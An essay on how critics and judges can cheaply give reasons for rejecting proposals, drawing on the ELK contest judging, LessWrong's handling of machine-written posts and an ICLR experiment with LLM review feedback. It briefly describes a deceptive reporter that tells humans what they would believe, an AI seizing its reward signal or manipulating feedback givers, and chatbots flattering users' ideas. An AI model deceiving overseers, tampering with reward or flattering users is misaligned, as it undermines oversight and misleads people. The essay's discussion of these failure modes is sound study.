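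This rough estimate of the time saved uses invented numbers. Answering 90% of the entries, or 177 proposals, one by one would take about 89 hours at half an hour each. If writing up each of the sixteen families takes two hours and assigning each proposal to a family takes three minutes, the total is about 41 hours. With 1,000 proposals in the same sixteen families, the total would be 82 hours instead of 500.

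One family of entries relied on continuity and proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while putting up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. Someone watching the video would notice the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up in about two milliseconds, between two frames, and nothing looks wrong. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. A reporter that predicts what a person would believe answers "gone" nine times and then "safe", so it would be penalised.

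To apply the penalty, trainers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The judges' counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes its internal state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer sharply and is penalized for it. The judges also considered training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but they weren't sure that a smooth representation always exists. They pointed out that a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

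An entrant who reads this learns what broke the idea and that a repair would need a better measure of change. Some other explanations are much shorter. For example, several people suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agree. The judges answered that this helps only if some reporters are already honest, and that dishonest ones may agree with one another even more than honest ones do.

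The judges saved time partly by leaving entrants to work out which family of proposals their own belonged to. One entrant commented that their proposal seemed hardly different from the ones that made the reporter useful to a second AI. They realised that hidden codes might defeat it too, but still asked for feedback on where they had gone wrong.

The entrant who disputed his counterexample had a harder time. The judges had put his proposal in a family but hadn't listed his name there, because he had won a prize for a different proposal. The organiser who answered him spent most of the exchange looking at the wrong submission. Sorting proposals into families is quick, but when a judge sorts one wrongly, its author gets a good explanation of a mistake that other proposals made and his didn't.

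The judges warned that not winning a prize "isn't a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". They gave prizes to proposals that they thought survived every counterexample listed so far, so a single counterexample could keep an interesting idea from winning anything. They also admitted to fuzzy judgement calls, slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes they had no time to correct. With a warning like this, judges can tell every entrant not to treat a rejection as proof that their idea is worthless, and it takes a few minutes to write however many people enter.

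### Links and standard reasons

A critic who isn't running a contest can reuse other people's explanations. For instance, it takes about a minute to write "Your penalty would punish honest reporters too" and link to the judges' section on continuity.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* answers a whole class of claims, those of people who believe they have made a major discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT. Its main argument is that many more people have been fooled in this way than have made real breakthroughs, so anyone who thinks they have one should run some checks. This base rate doesn't identify a flaw in anybody's theory, but the checks give the recipient something to do next, unlike just saying "this isn't real".

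The tick-box reasons in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* vary a lot in how much they would help an author. "Clearer Introduction" means that the moderator struggled to judge the post because it was long and the opening didn't explain its goal. The advice is to make the main point obvious in the first couple of paragraphs and, ideally, to hint at the strongest argument for it, which most people could do in an afternoon. "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" lists what the moderators want, such as good reasoning and new evidence, and suggests reading more, which could apply to nearly any rejected post. If moderators ticked this box for seven in ten rejected posts about AI, an author would learn only about half a bit from it, compared with 3.3 bits from a box they ticked for one in ten.

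Moderators often add a personal message to the standard text, or send one in its place. Since the rejections are public, a reason can also help people who haven't submitted anything yet. The new member who wrote *A letter to the editor* read the moderators' comments on rejected posts to find out what the site wouldn't accept.

People also get some reasons before they have written anything. Anyone who starts a first post on LessWrong sees a message comparing the post to a university application. In it, the moderators ask new users to open with their main point and address existing counterarguments. They add that they would ideally give each person a lot of guidance, but don't have the "bandwidth". One reader objected that the message would make new users wait too long and discard good ideas. Raemon also worried that it would mostly delay scrupulous people, who may be the most likely to write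 good posts. A week after the message went up, though, the number of people submitting hadn't obviously fallen.

A reason that is quick to write can still be useless to the person who gets it. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a rejected newcomer says that critics who called them a "nut job" were doing them a favour, but needed to explain it "in a way that I'm able to understand". A critic can't write an introduction to the field for everyone who needs one. In a minute, the best they can do is probably to add a link to an existing introduction to their one-line objection.

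### Proposals written with language models

Language models have made the queue longer, because they can turn a vague idea into a long, fluent proposal almost instantly. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy on machine-written text said there were four or five such posts a day. Later that year, Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting descriptions of some emergent, recursive process they believed they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague counted about eight a day over the previous month, up from less than one. Chatbots may have been sending people there. A commenter spent twenty minutes asking several of them where to publish this kind of work, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

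Eight months later, Raemon was getting fewer of these and more posts that looked like research. Typically, someone with a degree in another subject had spent months on machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT. The posts seemed plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

Posts like these take longer to reject and weaken the case for explaining why. A long, careful proposal used to be fairly good evidence that its author had worked hard on it and would study an objection. Raemon guessed that the team was rejecting more than three quarters of new users for low-quality machine-written text. Suppose only a quarter of recipients would search for the flaw as hard as the newcomer in the earlier example if given no explanation. Withholding a half-hour explanation then saves time overall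 if an expert's hour is worth more than 2.4 learner hours, down from 9.6. But withholding a one-minute reason saves time only if an expert's hour is worth more than 72 learner hours.

The author may not hold the views in the proposal. One commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy on LLM writing wanted people to write their own text so that readers could see how they think and ask follow-up questions. If the author pastes each objection into a chatbot and returns ten minutes later with a new version, the critic does all the work and neither of them learns anything.

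The 2025 policy asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words they wrote with an AI's help. An author who followed it would spend at least 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, which a moderator who reads 250 words a minute could read in eight. Without the rule, the author might spend only one minute on the post.

Moderators can't check how long someone spent, however, and in 2026 LessWrong began to rely more on software. Established users must put machine-written text in labelled blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts if a detector finds too much of it outside those blocks. First-time users can use almost none. An author whose text looks suspicious gets a notice headed "Not obviously not Language Model" and is invited to message the moderators to convince them that the author is a real person.

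Giving this reason takes the moderators very little effort because software can do the checking, but it concerns the prose, not the idea. People with good ideas and people with hopeless ones get the same notice, and both may conclude that they only need to rewrite the text. The notice can also be wrong, and some people have trouble avoiding it. A commenter who had scored over 90 on an English test for foreign students said it was very hard to write polished English that didn't sound like an AI. The moderators advise writing in one's own language and having a model translate it word for word.

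A later version of LessWrong's notice explains more fully why the author may be mistaken. The moderators warn that language models tend to agree with whatever people say and aren't good enough at judging ideas. An author who was sure of a proposal because a chatbot praised it now has a specific reason to doubt it.

The EA Forum, by contrast, used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI (EA Forum, 2026). Some disclosed AI use even though they hadn't used it to write, while others falsely claimed to have substantially edited a machine's draft. In July 2026 the forum decided to try labelling posts automatically with a detector. In the discussion of *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, the head of the forum's online team was unsure about a general rule against machine-written posts, because a model had helped someone write up ideas that might otherwise never have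 appeared.

SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before publication, had to weigh the same interests. Its moderators wanted to keep out low-quality machine-written papers without spending too long on each one. But Cohen (2026), who helped write the site's policy, said many independent researchers want to meet scholarly standards and "need guidance" to do so.

One commenter on Raemon's post suggested that LessWrong raise its general standard above what a chatbot can produce and open a separate channel with lower standards for students. Guidance would then go mainly to people who can use it, because moderators could save their explanations for the student channel. They would still have to keep chatbots out of that channel.

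### Criticism written by machines

Language models can also reduce the work of criticism. In 2022, people collecting ideas for AI research assistants suggested a tool that would take an alignment proposal and return the standard objections. One of their examples was a plan to keep an AI off the internet and train it on human feedback. The sample answer was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could seize control of the reward signal or manipulate the people giving the feedback. A newcomer could get this common objection within seconds, without taking up an expert's time.

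*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on a more modest use, in which a model comments on the criticism itself. Reviewers for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, received automated feedback on their reviews. The experiment was a response to a common complaint from authors at AI conferences, who often get short reviews with criticisms like "not novel".

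They divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive feedback. The system made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote separate sets of comments, one merged them, one removed errors and nitpicks, and the last formatted the result. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted its comments, visible only to the reviewer and the conference's chairs. The comments asked for more detail where a criticism was vague, pointed out passages that might already answer a question, and suggested rewording unprofessional remarks. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

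The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews, and reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Each additional revision cost about three dollars, not counting the reviewer's time. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89, though Thakkar and colleagues took these pairs from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors' replies to reviewers were also 6% longer in the feedback group. The conference didn't accept significantly more of the papers whose reviewers could get feedback, and the experiment didn't measure whether authors learned more.

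One reviewer had written only that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. The system prompted the reviewer to explain why that was a problem for this paper. The reviewer then named earlier work that had gone beyond the assumption and suggested what the authors could add. A similar prompt in response to a comment like "This won't work" could help when the critic knows the flaw and hasn't bothered to state it. But reviewers adopted only about 18% of the system's suggestions.

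The system prompted reviewers to give reasons but rarely supplied any itself. It seldom flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it could do so only when the misunderstanding was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it. The experiment is therefore hardly any evidence that a model can find the right reason, though it is good evidence that a model can detect when one is missing.

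Thakkar and colleagues describe an earlier survey that comes closer to this question. In it, 308 researchers received GPT-4 feedback on their papers, and 57.4% found it helpful, while 82.4% thought it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. But an author can find an objection helpful even if it is wrong, and some human reviewers are very bad. A later system reduced the share of generic comments from 60% to 29%. Another study, published after the ICLR experiment, had models rewrite toxic sentences in reviews, and human judges preferred 80% of the new versions. So models can also soften a critic's tone with very little effort from the critic.

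Accuracy is harder to establish, because models can be too easily impressed. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes a researcher giving Gemini 3.0 a paper that another model had written. Gemini called it a breakthrough, then changed its assessment as soon as the researcher pointed out the prior work. A newcomer usually doesn't know the prior work, so they would have been left with the praise. Newer models are considerably better and can probably find many flaws that Gemini 3.0 would have missed. Claude agents have since beaten human researchers on some alignment problems that have a numerical score, but a newcomer's proposal rarely comes with one.

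Machine-written objections can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as the newcomer can check them quickly. Suppose a model lists k objections, each of which takes c hours to check, and that there is a chance h that the real flaw is among them. If finding the flaw alone would take s hours, the list saves time when

k·c < h·s

Suppose a critic lists five objections, each of which takes a learner half an hour to check. If there is a 60% chance that the list includes the flaw, and finding the flaw without the list would take eight hours, checking takes 2.5 hours and saves 4.8 on average. If each check takes an hour, checking takes slightly more time than it saves. Beginners need the objections most, but they are also the slowest at checking them and the most likely to believe a wrong one.

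Newcomers can improve their chances by asking a model for a specific case in which their proposal fails, instead of asking whether it is good. They have no way to check praise, but they can work through a counterexample step by step and show it to a peer if they get stuck. Experts can also confirm or reject a counterexample much faster than they could find one.

Researchers could measure how accurate these objections are by giving a model proposals from the contest that human judges have already rejected, and counting how often it names the judges' counterexample or another that the judges accept. The 2022 entries wouldn't be a fair test, because the judges published their counterexamples and current models have probably been trained on them. The organizers of a new contest could run the test on its entries before announcing the results.

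### When there is no time for a reason

Lack of time is a good excuse for not writing a full explanation, but when a critic has only one proposal to answer, it rarely excuses giving a verdict without any reason.

Lack of time is a better excuse when someone has to reject hundreds of proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute left about 700 applications off its shortlist in its first funding round. Spending half an hour explaining each rejection would take 350 hours, and even a minute each would take nearly twelve. An institution that funds research can probably spare twelve hours, but a volunteer judge may not be able to. The volunteer can still publish the most common reasons for rejection and warn applicants that some decisions will be wrong.

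Critics may fear that even a short reason will start an argument, but arguments add little time overall if most recipients accept the reason or go away. If one author in thirty disputes it and each dispute takes an hour, the average rejection takes two minutes longer. A critic who can't spare that time could say in advance that they won't reply.

A bare verdict is also reasonable when nobody is likely to read the reason, as with a proposal that somebody generated with a chatbot in a minute and posted on ten forums. Critics should be careful with this excuse, because they can mistake a beginner's clumsy English for a chatbot's prose. A critic who has already explained a problem to a newcomer can also reply "same problem as before" to a third version of the same idea.

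Forum voters have the best case for not giving reasons. Someone who reads fifty posts a day can't comment on every one they dislike, and thirty people writing the same objection under one proposal would waste everyone's time. But once one of them has written "Fails: the reporter can answer at random", the other twenty-nine can upvote that comment. This takes no longer than a silent downvote and shows the author which objection they share.
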